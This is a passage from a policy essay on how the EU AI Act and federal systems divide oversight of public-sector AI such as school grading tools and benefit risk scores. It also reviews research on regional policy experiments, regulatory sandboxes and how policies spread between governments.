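The Act largely prevents members from imposing stricter rules of their own on companies that sell AI. Its recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose, state that members may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. The Act allows stricter national laws in a few areas, such as face recognition by the police and the protection of employees, but it gives no such general permission for schools, benefits or courts. France would probably be breaking EU law if it required every seller of grading software to pass an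 additional national test.

A member state has more freedom over what its own offices do. The Act does not oblige any school to use AI, and classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws. The treaties also make teaching and the organisation of schools a national responsibility. A national law allowing only teachers to award final grades would therefore probably stand, even though it would make grading tools less useful. A benefits ministry could likewise require an officer to read each file before stopping a payment, or use its contracts to require more test results than the Act does.

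The boundary is uncertain because the recital mentions "use" as well as marketing. A national ban on all risk scores in welfare could count as a rule about how the state treats claimants or as a restriction on the AI market, and the Court of Justice may have to decide which. American states face a similar division between controlling their own purchases and regulating providers.

### Who the national authorities are

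The members were late in setting up this system. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities and a single point of contact to deal with the Commission and other members. Marcelin found that the Commission's list contained eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026.

That count understated what members had done domestically. By September 2026, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had mapped 72 authorities in the 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including some not yet on the Commission's lists. Only about two of the 30 countries, including Bulgaria, still lacked a defined arrangement. The mapping classes 67% of the countries as "federated" and 26.7% as "centralised".

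A "federated" country in the mapping spreads the work across existing national agencies, such as those for data protection, finance and telecommunications, while a "centralised" one gives most of it to a single agency. The labels don't describe how power is divided between a centre and its regions, so a country without any regional government could be federated in this sense. The categories are also rough. The database lists 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 countries, an average of fewer than one and a half each, which is hard to reconcile with two-thirds of the countries dividing enforcement among several agencies, unless the database records mainly the lead ones.

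Spain is the best-known centralised case in the mapping. It created a dedicated agency, AESIA, before the Act became law. But the bill that the Spanish government presented in March 2025 assigned oversight of AI in the courts to the General Council of the Judiciary, and oversight of some other uses to the data protection and financial authorities. AESIA is therefore a strong lead agency but not the only one. Spain's regions run the schools and many social services, so a national agency will check how regional bodies use AI.

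Ireland is much smaller and has no regions with comparable powers, but it distributed oversight instead of centralizing it. In 2025 it named 15 authorities, most of them existing regulators, and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. A health regulator already knows hospitals and their equipment, but no regulator knows every public service as well, and someone with a complaint about a benefits system may have trouble finding the right office.

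Germany is the most useful of the three for studying how oversight is divided between levels of government, because it is a federation whose Länder run the schools, the police and most courts. Although the Länder also normally carry out federal law, in the Bundesrat they argued for more central supervision of AI. The Bundesrat (2025) pointed out that checking AI in products such as machines requires rare specialists whom industry also wants to hire, and that the Länder would have to compete with each other for these people if they were given the task.

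During the debate on Germany's law to carry out the AI Act, the Bundesrat asked for the central authority to have a wider role, including oversight of AI in products that other authorities already supervise (Bundesrat and Bundesregierung, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). Bundesrat committees also suggested giving the task to the federation for a limited period, so that the Länder would not build parallel offices before anyone knew whether they were needed. The time limit was meant to push the federation and the Länder towards a lasting agreement.

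Germany's law implementing the EU's AI regulation passed the Bundestag, the lower house, in June 2026. A Bundesrat committee still wanted a fundamental revision (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), but the full chamber let the law through on 10 July. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy, telecommunications and postal networks, is the central market surveillance and coordinating authority under the law (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026).

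The mapping's "centralised" label is thus reasonable for the supervision of companies but not very informative about the use of AI in German classrooms. Each Land's education ministry still decides whether its schools may use a grading tool and what teachers must do with the results. The Länder's argument about scarce experts is strongest for testing a product that is the same everywhere. Checking how a particular school uses the product takes fewer engineers and more knowledge of the school, so the argument is weaker there.

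### What the 2026 amendments moved to Brussels

Only the AI Office, a part of the Commission, may enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, also gives the Office sole authority over systems built on these models if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The same applies to AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

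The regulation's exceptions include the administration of justice, critical infrastructure and AI systems that the police provide. The AI Office has authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group, so public bodies that buy their systems remain under national supervision.

| System | Supervisor of the provider | Supervisor of the public body |
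|---|---|---|
| Essay grader from a company that also built the underlying model | AI Office | National authority |
| Essay grader that a start-up built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Benefit score that uses no general-purpose model | National authority | National authority |
| Research assistant for judges, from a company that also built the underlying model | National authority | National authority |

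The European Parliament and Council justified the change by the need for coherence, since the Commission already had sole responsibility for the models themselves. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, because an office that has examined a model is better placed to judge a grading tool built on it than 27 authorities starting from nothing. But who supervises the provider depends on who built the model, even though the two essay graders in the table might do the same job in the same school and a fault in either would hurt pupils equally.

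Authorities also have to coordinate when one oversees a system's provider and another oversees its deployer. Suppose a French authority finds that a school's AI grading system marks down pupils who write in a second language, and suspects that the design is at fault. If the provider falls under the AI Office, the French authority has to send a reasoned request through France's single point of contact. The AI Office then has up to four months to state whether it will act. A member state without a working contact point would have no proper channel for this request.

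Incident reports also take an indirect route. The provider reports a serious incident to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company has its European base in Dublin, that is an Irish authority, even if the incident happened in a French school. The new provision does not expressly require the AI Office to tell the French authority too.

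The AI Office in turn depends on national authorities. It must notify them before restricting a system on their market, and a national authority must assist when the Office needs access to a public body's data or AI system.

### What applies in December 2027 and August 2030

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include education, benefits and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards and many national authorities were behind schedule, and the European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

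Under the revised Article 111(2), the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market or in service before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

If a company first sells a benefit-scoring system in November 2027, an agency that uses it can wait until August 2030 to write its fundamental rights impact assessment, as long as the design stays the same. The grace period applies to a type and model of system, so a second agency could buy the same system in 2029 and also wait until August 2030. If the company instead launched the system in December 2027, it and its customers would have to comply at once. Providers therefore have a reason to sell a first copy before the deadline.

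A private school that uses an old grading system may never have to comply, because the 2030 deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities. The deadline would presumably apply to a grading system designed for both public and private schools.

Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's recitals equate it with a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. An old benefit score has never had such an assessment. A provider that retrains one each year on new claims could call this routine maintenance, but a claimant's lawyer could argue that it produces a new model. National authorities will have to decide this first, and their decisions may differ.

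## Does regional freedom produce useful experiments?

When regions oversee the same kind of AI system in different ways, they may discover which way works best. This is one of the oldest arguments for federalism. When the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law requiring a licence to make and sell ice in 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that one willing state could act as a "laboratory" and test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". American judges still cite the passage when they defend the powers of the states.

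Regions must do more than adopt different policies to run an experiment. Wiseman and Owen (2018), in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, list six features of a policy experiment: a hypothesis, a difference in policy that tests it, control of other possible causes, data and analysis, a written record, and repetition with adjustments. They accept that few policies score well on all six. A government deciding whether to copy a neighbour's policy needs at least a comparison, a measured outcome and a published result.

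Suppose a region starts requiring two officers to read every claim that a risk score flags, and wrongly stopped payments fall by a fifth. The second reader may have caused the fall, but so may a simpler benefit form introduced in the same year. Comparison with a similar region that adopted only the form would help separate the two effects. If neither region counted wrongly stopped payments before the change, nobody can detect a fall. Even if the fall is measured, only the first region's claimants benefit unless it shares its figures.

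### Waiting for a neighbour to pay

A good trial costs money, and other regions can use its lessons for free. Suppose a trial of a benefit score costs 10, and its lessons are worth 6 to the region that runs it and 6 to each of four neighbours. The trial is worth 30 in total, but a region that ran it alone would lose 4, so no region runs it. Two regions could split the cost and gain 1 each, but each would rather be one of the three that pay nothing. A central grant of slightly more than 4 would be enough to get the trial started.

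Elections can further discourage regions from experimenting. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) treats policymakers as politicians who want to keep their jobs. They can lose votes if a trial fails, while a successful trial also helps rivals elsewhere who took no risk.

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, worked out when a central government would experiment more than free regions. His model has two regions and two periods. In each period a policymaker chooses between a familiar policy and an untested one, and a trial in the first period gives both regions information for the second. Free regions ignore what their neighbour learns from their trials. The central government takes this into account, but the model requires it to use the same policy everywhere.

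In Strumpf's model, the centre experiments more than the regions do when an untested policy is likely to have similar results across regions. A larger number of regions also favours the centre, because each region can wait for more neighbours to try the policy first. Regions may do better when there are several untested policies, since each learns more by trying something its neighbours are not trying. Oversight of AI fits this case quite well. For example, one region could test a second reader, another a cap on flagged claims, and a third a letter that explains the score. However, the centre can also experiment too much, because each of its trials exposes everyone to an untested policy at once.

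Economists disagree about whether similar regions make better experimenters. Cheng and Li (2019), in *Laboratories of Democracy*, find that regions that set their own policies learn more than a centralized country only if they are sufficiently alike, which is almost the reverse of Strumpf's result. The answer evidently depends on how economists model politics, so neither result is a safe guide to whether the German Länder, for example, are too similar to experiment well.

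American states do pass many new policies. Tyler and Gerken attribute this mainly to networks of interest groups, activists and funders. An AI provider can play a similar part. A company that sells one score to twenty agencies can spread the cost of a trial across all of them, which weakens the free-riding problem. But it has an obvious interest in publishing only the trials that went well.

### How regions make their trials less useful to others

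Free-riding can also affect what regions try. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, show that free regions may deliberately test policies their neighbours would not want to copy. Their model has two regions and three steps:

1. Each region picks a design to develop, such as a more or less cautious benefit score. The regions have different ideals, and each loses more the further its final design lies from its own.
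2. Each region decides whether to pay for a trial. A trial costs *k*, succeeds with probability *p*, and adds 1 to the value of the design if it succeeds.
3. Both regions see the results, and each adopts either its own design or its neighbour's.

One region's trial helps its neighbour only when it succeeds and the neighbour's own trial fails. The neighbour may then switch to the successful design, and it loses less by switching if that design is close to its ideal. The two regions together would therefore do best by developing designs slightly closer to each other than their ideals are.

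Two regions that are free to choose their own designs can end up testing ones that neither likes best. Each wants the other to run a trial too, in case its own fails. But if one region tests a design that the other likes, the other is tempted to copy it and skip its own trial. So each region moves its design away from its neighbour's taste, just far enough that the neighbour prefers to pay for its own trial. Both would be better off if they promised to test their ideal designs, but neither can hold the other to that promise.

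Now suppose both regions know that a central government will impose one of their two designs on everyone after the trials. If only one design succeeds, the government picks it. Otherwise, it picks the one closer to the national median voter's preferences, which nobody knows exactly beforehand. Each region then has a further reason to run a trial, because without a success of its own it may have to adopt its neighbour's design, even a failed one. Since the neighbour needs less encouragement to run a trial, each region can also develop a design closer to what both want.

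In a numerical example, Callander and Harstad set *p* at 1/3 and *k* at 1/4 and measure losses by squared distance. Their formulas give the following results for two regions whose ideals are 0.3 apart.

| Arrangement | Distance between the two designs | Expected gain per region |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice for the two together | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Regions choose freely | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Centre imposes one design after the trials | 0.56 | 0.21 |

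The centre improves results here even though its final decision is crude. For example, it makes one region give up a working design even when both trials succeed. If the regions' ideal designs are more than about 0.35 apart, this loss outweighs the better incentives, and the regions do better choosing freely. Under free choice, regions with ideals 0.5 apart test their ideal designs and each expects to gain 0.25, more than regions with ideals 0.3 apart. Regions that differ somewhat can therefore do better than regions that are nearly alike.

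In the model, imposing one design later can beat free choice only if trials are unlikely to succeed. If a trial succeeds at least half the time, free choice always does better, because successful regions would too often have to give up designs that work. Free choice also does better whenever the number of regions is at least 1/*p*, where *p* is each trial's chance of success. Later harmonization could therefore help Australia's six states only if that chance were below one in six. The threshold is one in 27 for the 27 EU members and one in 50 for the 50 American states. This kind of contest looks useful for a few regions trying something difficult, but hardly useful for a whole continent testing ordinary ways to supervise a benefit score.

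Regions must also expect the centre to act. American states have little reason to expect this, since Congress has not yet passed a law replacing their AI rules. In the model, free regions can reach the best outcome without harmonization if a region that copies a success has to pay the region that developed it. A centre that imposes one design can never reach that outcome.

### Searching in parallel

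Regional freedom has another advantage if finding a good policy resembles a search among many possible combinations. *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000) uses mathematical and computer models of organizations whose units search at the same time and then combine their findings. In these models, the benefit of searching this way rose and then fell as the problem became harder.

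A single office can plausibly solve an easy problem by itself. Setting the threshold for flagging claims may be one, if the agency has good records. Finding the right mix of threshold, staff training and letters to claimants is harder. Several agencies searching at once are less likely to get stuck on the same mediocre answer, and one can combine another's better letter with its own better training. But if every part depends on all the others, a letter that works in one agency may fail in the next, and combining partial successes achieves little.

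The result assumes that the regions actually search. As Strumpf points out, Kollman, Miller and Page built the governments' learning strategies into an earlier version of the model instead of deriving them from the governments' interests, so no region could choose to wait for the others' results. Such free-riding tends to undermine parallel search.

### China's centrally organized trials

A central government can try different policies in different places, unlike the one in Strumpf's model, which applies a single policy everywhere. China's ministries regularly test policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) studied this system from 1980 onwards and found that it produced trials on a very large scale but also misled the government that ran them.

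Wang and Yang used 19,812 official documents to identify 633 trials that 98 central ministries and commissions had started by 2020. A typical trial had about two rounds and lasted a little over two years. Just under 54% of the policies were adopted nationally. The centre thus dropped many policies, but it seldom announced a failure. Most unsuccessful trials just stopped expanding instead.

The national planning commission tells ministries to choose a balanced set of places, but in 80.7% of the trials, the chosen places were richer on average than the rest. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' interests. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had political connections. Once a trial began, local governments spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested. When the same policies later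 went nationwide, the other places did not make a similar increase.

The ministries did not fully correct for any of this. If a county's income from land sales doubled during a trial through luck unrelated to the policy, the policy's chance of becoming national rose by 2.9 percentage points. The policies' average effect on local growth was 74% smaller after they spread beyond the trial sites. Growth is a narrow measure of success for a policy on, say, health care, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

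One trial let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the prefectures in between. It began in comparatively rich counties, which did well. Later rounds included poorer counties, where growth suffered. Wang and Yang project that a national roll-out would have had no net effect on growth, because gains in some counties would have cancelled losses in others. The central government never extended the policy nationwide.

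An AI pilot can have the same bias. A ministry might test a benefit score in its best-run office, with extra investigators and a manager who hopes for promotion, and then send the tool to an office with old records and half the staff. The British housing benefit score also looked much better in its pilot than in later use. Trials in free regions can be biased too, since a state that volunteers may be unusually well prepared, but Wang and Yang cite research that found only limited selection of this kind among the American states that lead in new policies.

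### Experiments under federal direction

Wiseman and Owen argue that in the United States, too, the federal government has run many of the more rigorous policy experiments. Their main example is soil conservation. After the dust storms of the 1930s, the Department of Agriculture built research stations in farming areas, tested ways of keeping topsoil in place, and studied how to persuade farmers to use them. The programme later grew into a joint effort with states and local bodies and has produced hundreds of scientific papers.

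Another of their cases is Jobs-Plus, an employment programme for people in public housing. In each participating city, researchers randomly chose which eligible housing developments would get the programme and used the others for comparison. A housing authority acting alone would have had little reason to leave out some of its own tenants so that other cities could learn from the results.

Wiseman and Owen do not count state and federal experiments, so their cases show only that federal experiments can be good. Their explanation is still convincing. The federal government has more money and specialists, can coordinate different treatments in different places, and has staff across the country who know local conditions. It can also design a trial and leave states or towns to carry it out. In a trial of safeguards for a benefit score, the federal government could pay for the trial, randomise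 the sites and set the outcome that everyone records, while each region proposed the safeguard it wanted to test.

Central bodies learn much less when they change the rules for everyone at once. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council cited early experience with the AI Act, which had revealed delays. That experience could not show whether the Act's rules protect people better than other rules would, because every member state was under the same ones.

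### What AI sandboxes have produced

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop or test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The original AI Act required every EU member to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026, alone or jointly with other members. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed that the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox in 2028.

A company in an EU sandbox agrees on a plan with the national authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it pays no administrative fines for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for harm to other people. At the end, the authority writes a report on what happened, which the public can read only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must also publish yearly reports on their sandboxes as a whole, or summaries of those reports.

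So far, sandboxes have mostly clarified the law. Spain began a pilot before the Act's main duties applied and chose twelve high-risk systems for it in 2025. The pilot has mainly produced public guides to compliance. In Norway, which is outside the EU, the data protection authority runs an older sandbox that covers AI. The national welfare agency used it to examine a model for predicting the length of people's sick leave. The published report found that the agency probably had legal authority to use such a model, but that its authority to train one on claimants' past records was less clear.

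In the United States, Utah opened an office for such agreements in 2024. One of its first was with ElizaChat, a company that planned a mental health chatbot for teenagers in schools. In 2025, the state passed a law on mental health chatbots. Texas created its own sandbox in House Bill 149, which lets approved companies test their systems for up to 36 months.

Regulatory sandboxes can provide useful legal guidance. An answer from Norway, for example, can save another welfare agency from building a model it isn't legally allowed to train. But a sandbox that checks whether a company can meet the rules does not measure whether its tool helps pupils learn more or reduces the number of payments claimants lose by mistake.

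### Why an unmeasured pilot teaches little

Official lists of regional AI systems do not record whether each system has a published evaluation, so it is hard to say how many do. Connecticut's inventory must include what each system does, who supplied it and whether the agency assessed it before use, but not whether decisions improved. The EU's impact assessments, completed before first use, describe expected harm. Neither the American state laws nor the Australian framework requires an agency to publish a comparison of a system's results with those from before it was introduced, or from a place that did not use it.

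Some places have voluntarily evaluated their systems, which shows that evaluation is feasible for a single county or city. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a score since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. It commissioned Stanford University researchers to compare decisions before and after it introduced the score, and they found that staff identified more of the children who needed further help without investigating many more families. Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applications and then dropped it. Several researchers have also studied American courts before and after the courts adopted risk scores for bail.

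A pilot without a comparison can look successful when it is not. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 claims flagged by a score and finds errors in 300. If investigators would have found errors in 30% of claims chosen at random, the score adds nothing. If they would have found errors in 25%, it adds only five percentage points, which the agency has to weigh against the score's price and the distress it causes to people with correct claims. The agency cannot distinguish these cases using only the flagged claims.

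To find out, the agency would have to send some randomly chosen claims to the same investigators, without telling them which claims the score had flagged. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing 30% from 25% takes about 1,250 claims in each group. A council that investigates 500 claims a year would need five years, and by then the provider would probably have replaced the model. Five similar councils could finish in one year if they used the same version of the score and agreed on what counts as an error.

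## Do good rules spread from one region to another?

A region's trial helps people elsewhere only if other governments adopt what worked and avoid what failed. Researchers call the spread of a policy from one government to others policy diffusion. Andrew Karch's 2024 guide for the Center for the Study of Federalism gives the usual definition, which is that the existence of a policy in one state affects the likelihood that another state will adopt it. This definition covers bad policies as well as good ones.

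### Four routes

Suppose one region requires an officer to read every file before a risk score can stop a benefit payment, and a second region later passes the same rule. The second region may have learned from the first, having seen that fewer payments were wrongly stopped there. It may instead have imitated a larger or more admired region, whatever the rule achieved. A third possible reason is competition, in which a region responds to how another's choice affects its own economic prospects. The second region might have feared that providers would avoid the only strict market, and so waited until another region had the rule. Finally, the pressure may have come from above, for instance if the national government made the rule a condition of a grant.

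Of the four routes, only learning gives much reason to expect that good rules will spread further than bad ones. Karch warns that when competition or imitation drives diffusion, bad ideas may spread instead of good ones. But all four routes can produce the same pattern on a map, a cluster of neighbouring regions with the same rule.

### Smoking restrictions in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate the four routes. They followed all 675 American cities with at least 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. They used a different measure for each route and estimated all four effects together.

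| Route | Measure | Change in a city's odds of adopting a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities that already had it | About 38% higher for every 10 percentage points |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state already had it | About 58% higher |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without it, relative to the city's own | About 26% lower for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
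| Pressure | Whether the state had its own restriction | About 29% lower |
| Pressure | Whether state law blocked or limited local restrictions | About 94% lower |

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In an average year, a city without a given restriction had about a 1.5% chance of adopting it, so 58% higher odds correspond to a chance of about 2.3%.

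When this route was estimated alone, a restriction in the nearest larger city appeared to triple a city's odds of adopting one. When the routes were estimated together, much of this effect turned out to be learning from cities across the state, including that larger neighbour.

Shipan and Volden also used timing to check their measures. A city that wants to look like its neighbour should act quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence about a policy stays useful for years. When the researchers looked at what other cities had done two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by almost half, while the learning and competition effects fell by less than a quarter.

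Small cities imitated more than large ones did, and they learned less from other cities. A restriction in the nearest larger city raised the odds of adoption by 59% for a city of 50,000 people and by 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at a population of about 1.2 million. This is discouraging for AI oversight, because many of the bodies that buy grading tools and risk scores are small councils and school districts.

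The measure of learning is the weakest part of the study because it captures only the opportunity to learn. A city council could have copied other cities without reading any evaluations. Shipan and Volden defend the measure on the grounds that research had shown the restrictions to be effective and that cities rarely repealed them. The same defence would not work for most rules on public-sector AI, which lack such research.

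Pressure in this study mostly stopped cities from acting, either because a state restriction already covered their residents or because state law barred them from passing their own. Cities sometimes hurried to pass rules before such a ban took effect. North Carolina gave its local governments three months before a preemption law took effect, and they passed 89 smoking regulations in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

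### From neighbouring states to party allies

The most comprehensive study of how policies spread between American states is *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025). It traces 602 policies on 20 subjects, including education, crime and welfare benefits, across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. Most of the policies came from an existing database, and 53 came from economics papers that had studied their effects.

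DellaVigna and Kim looked at each state that had not yet adopted a policy in a given year and asked whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would predict. They measured similarity by distance, by population and economy, by the Republican share of the presidential vote, and by which party controlled the state government. On the first three measures, they counted the closest third of the other states as similar, and on the fourth, they counted the states under the same party.

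Their score for each kind of similarity is the probability that random adoption would have produced fewer adopters among the similar states, minus the probability that it would have produced more. Suppose 16 states have a policy, and five of them are among the 15 states nearest to Ohio. That is about what chance would produce, so the score is close to 0. If ten of the 16 are among the nearest 15, the score is almost 1. If far fewer of the nearest states have the policy than chance would produce, the score approaches −1.

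A statistical model then estimated how each score changed a state's odds of adopting the policy, holding the other scores constant. The table shows the model's coefficients converted into multipliers of those odds. A value of 1.5 means the odds are 50% higher when the score is 1 than when it is 0.

| Similar states by | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.43 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
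| Population and economy | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Republican vote share | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Party control of government | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.90 |

In the 2010s, a state had about a 5% chance of adopting a typical policy in a given year. For a state where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, that chance rose to about 9% if many other states controlled by the same party had adopted the policy. States with divided governments did not follow each other in this way.

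DellaVigna and Kim conclude that proximity was the best predictor before 2000 and party alignment has been since. The pattern is less consistent before 2000, because in the 1980s distance mattered no more than economic similarity or party control. Distance also remained important in the 2010s, so party influence has added to the influence of neighbours rather than replacing it.

Voters may have sorted themselves, so that those in states under the same party now want the same things. To test this explanation, DellaVigna and Kim added voters' policy views, taken from surveys, and migration between states for the 33 states with enough data. The coefficient for vote share fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the coefficient for party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. They infer that parties have been directing policy from the top down.

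They also compared the same states before and after one party took full control, which happened 118 times between 1990 and 2020. In the four years after a switch, a state became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy associated with the new governing party than one associated with its opponents. The adoption of politically neutral policies did not change. The 141 switches between 1950 and 1989 had no detectable partisan effect.

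The expansion of Medicaid from 2014 shows that a state's party politics can matter more than its residents' need. The federal government paid the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% afterwards. Republican-voting states had more residents who stood to benefit from the expansion, but they mostly delayed or refused it. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined.

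These results do not prove that states have stopped learning. Governments of the same party may face similar demands from voters and independently try the same solution, and *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* points out that this would look just like learning from allies. States may also learn only from governments they trust. A Texas agency might then never hear of a useful safeguard from Connecticut, and each party's states would miss what the other's had learned from their experiments.

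DellaVigna and Kim could not tell how well most of the 602 policies worked. Economists had evaluated 37 of those from recent decades, and found good results for 19 and poor or mixed results for 18. Party control predicted the spread of both groups about equally well, so good results evidently did not make a policy's spread less partisan. The comparison does not show whether the good policies spread further.

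### Children's health insurance and the pandemic

States have copied each other's successful programmes when the success was easy to see. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied changes that states made between 1998 and 2001 to the Children's Health Insurance Program, a joint federal and state scheme for children in low-income families. For every pair of states in each year, he examined whether one changed its programme to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones.

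Success mattered most in whether states copied changes that lowered a programme's costs, and it mattered more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did. States copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not simply their neighbours.

Volden's study ends in 2001, near the start of the period in which party alignment has been the strongest predictor of diffusion, so states might be less open-minded today. Conditions were also unusually good for learning, because every state was running a version of the same programme at the same time and national surveys counted uninsured children in all of them. No comparable survey counts the benefit claimants whom risk scores wrongly flag.

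Evidence can still matter in more partisan times. Shipan and Volden's *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* compares two American responses to COVID-19 in 2020. Stay-at-home orders spread from one state to 38 in little more than two weeks, before anyone could measure their effects. Mask mandates spread more slowly, and several states that had resisted them changed course after seeing results elsewhere. By one estimate, mandates in 15 states prevented at least 230,000 cases.

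DellaVigna and Kim analysed 76 state policies on COVID-19 and found that party control was an especially strong predictor of adoption. Evidence may still have persuaded some governments, while party loyalty may have made others harder to persuade. Public bodies in a hurry may also adopt similar methods with little evidence, as all four UK nations did when they adjusted exam grades statistically in summer 2020.

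### What officials do when they see the evidence

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested directly whether better information changes what officials do, which cannot be learned from records of past laws. They studied Brazilian mayors, who have considerable power over local policy. They worked with a national association of municipalities and chose a cheap measure with strong evidence behind it, a letter reminding people to pay their taxes.

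The experiment covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were due to attend a convention. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on the evidence, and about 38% of them came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent the letters by 10 percentage points. The average increase across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, was roughly 4 points.

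In a separate experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores in their own municipalities. Each could then learn the result of a real evaluation by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it. About a quarter did not change their estimates. Officials valued large studies more than small ones but did not prefer studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's.

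Lack of information was therefore an obstacle for some mayors, and a short meeting removed it. However, a reminder letter is easy to adopt because it costs little and brings in money, while a second reader for every flagged claim takes staff time. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a direct recommendation from the experimenters, without any evidence, might have had similar effects.

Ideology affects whether officials want to learn about policies elsewhere. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in national surveys of American local officials. The officials read short descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures, then said whether they wanted to learn more. Those whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less interested, but their interest recovered when the description emphasised that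 the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere.

This suggests that evidence and party cues can each overcome some resistance. But an official who asks to learn more in a survey hasn't committed to anything, so the experiments give little indication of how many cities would have changed their rules.

Even governments that run their own trials often fail to use the results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. The trials tested small changes to letters, emails and other messages to residents, such as reminders to pay a bill. The cities later adopted a tested change in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference to whether they did so.

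Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing messages but only 12% of the new messages. The gap also appeared for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so DellaVigna, Kim and Linos attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. Similarly, a benefits agency that wants to explain a risk score to claimants might do better to test a paragraph in its usual decision letter than a separate leaflet, because it could keep a successful paragraph without creating a new routine.

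### How AI laws spread between American states

American legislatures introduce far more AI bills than they pass. In 2025 they considered more than 1,000, and 38 states enacted about 100 new laws (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*). *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that such bills fail more often in richer states. Many bills would not regulate anything even if they passed. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) classifies 61.7% of state AI bills as regulatory and one in four as purely procedural, such as bills to set up a task force or order a report. A count of similar bills can therefore greatly overstate how much oversight has spread.

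Identical wording is better evidence that one bill influenced another. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) collected 1,564 state and 240 federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They compared each bill with three model bills, templates that outside groups offer to legislators. They counted a bill as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of a template.

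| Source of the model bill | Similar bills in 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights group | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday, a human resources software company | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total, matched a template, including five in Congress. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall in bills resembling Workday's. The method can miss ideas that legislators put into their own words. For example, journalists had linked a Connecticut bill to Workday's template, but it fell below the ten-sentence threshold.

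*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a separate analysis of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025, also found that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. Repetition within a state was common. Shared definitions still help a provider, which can work out once whether its product counts as an automated decision system, even if its duties differ from state to state.

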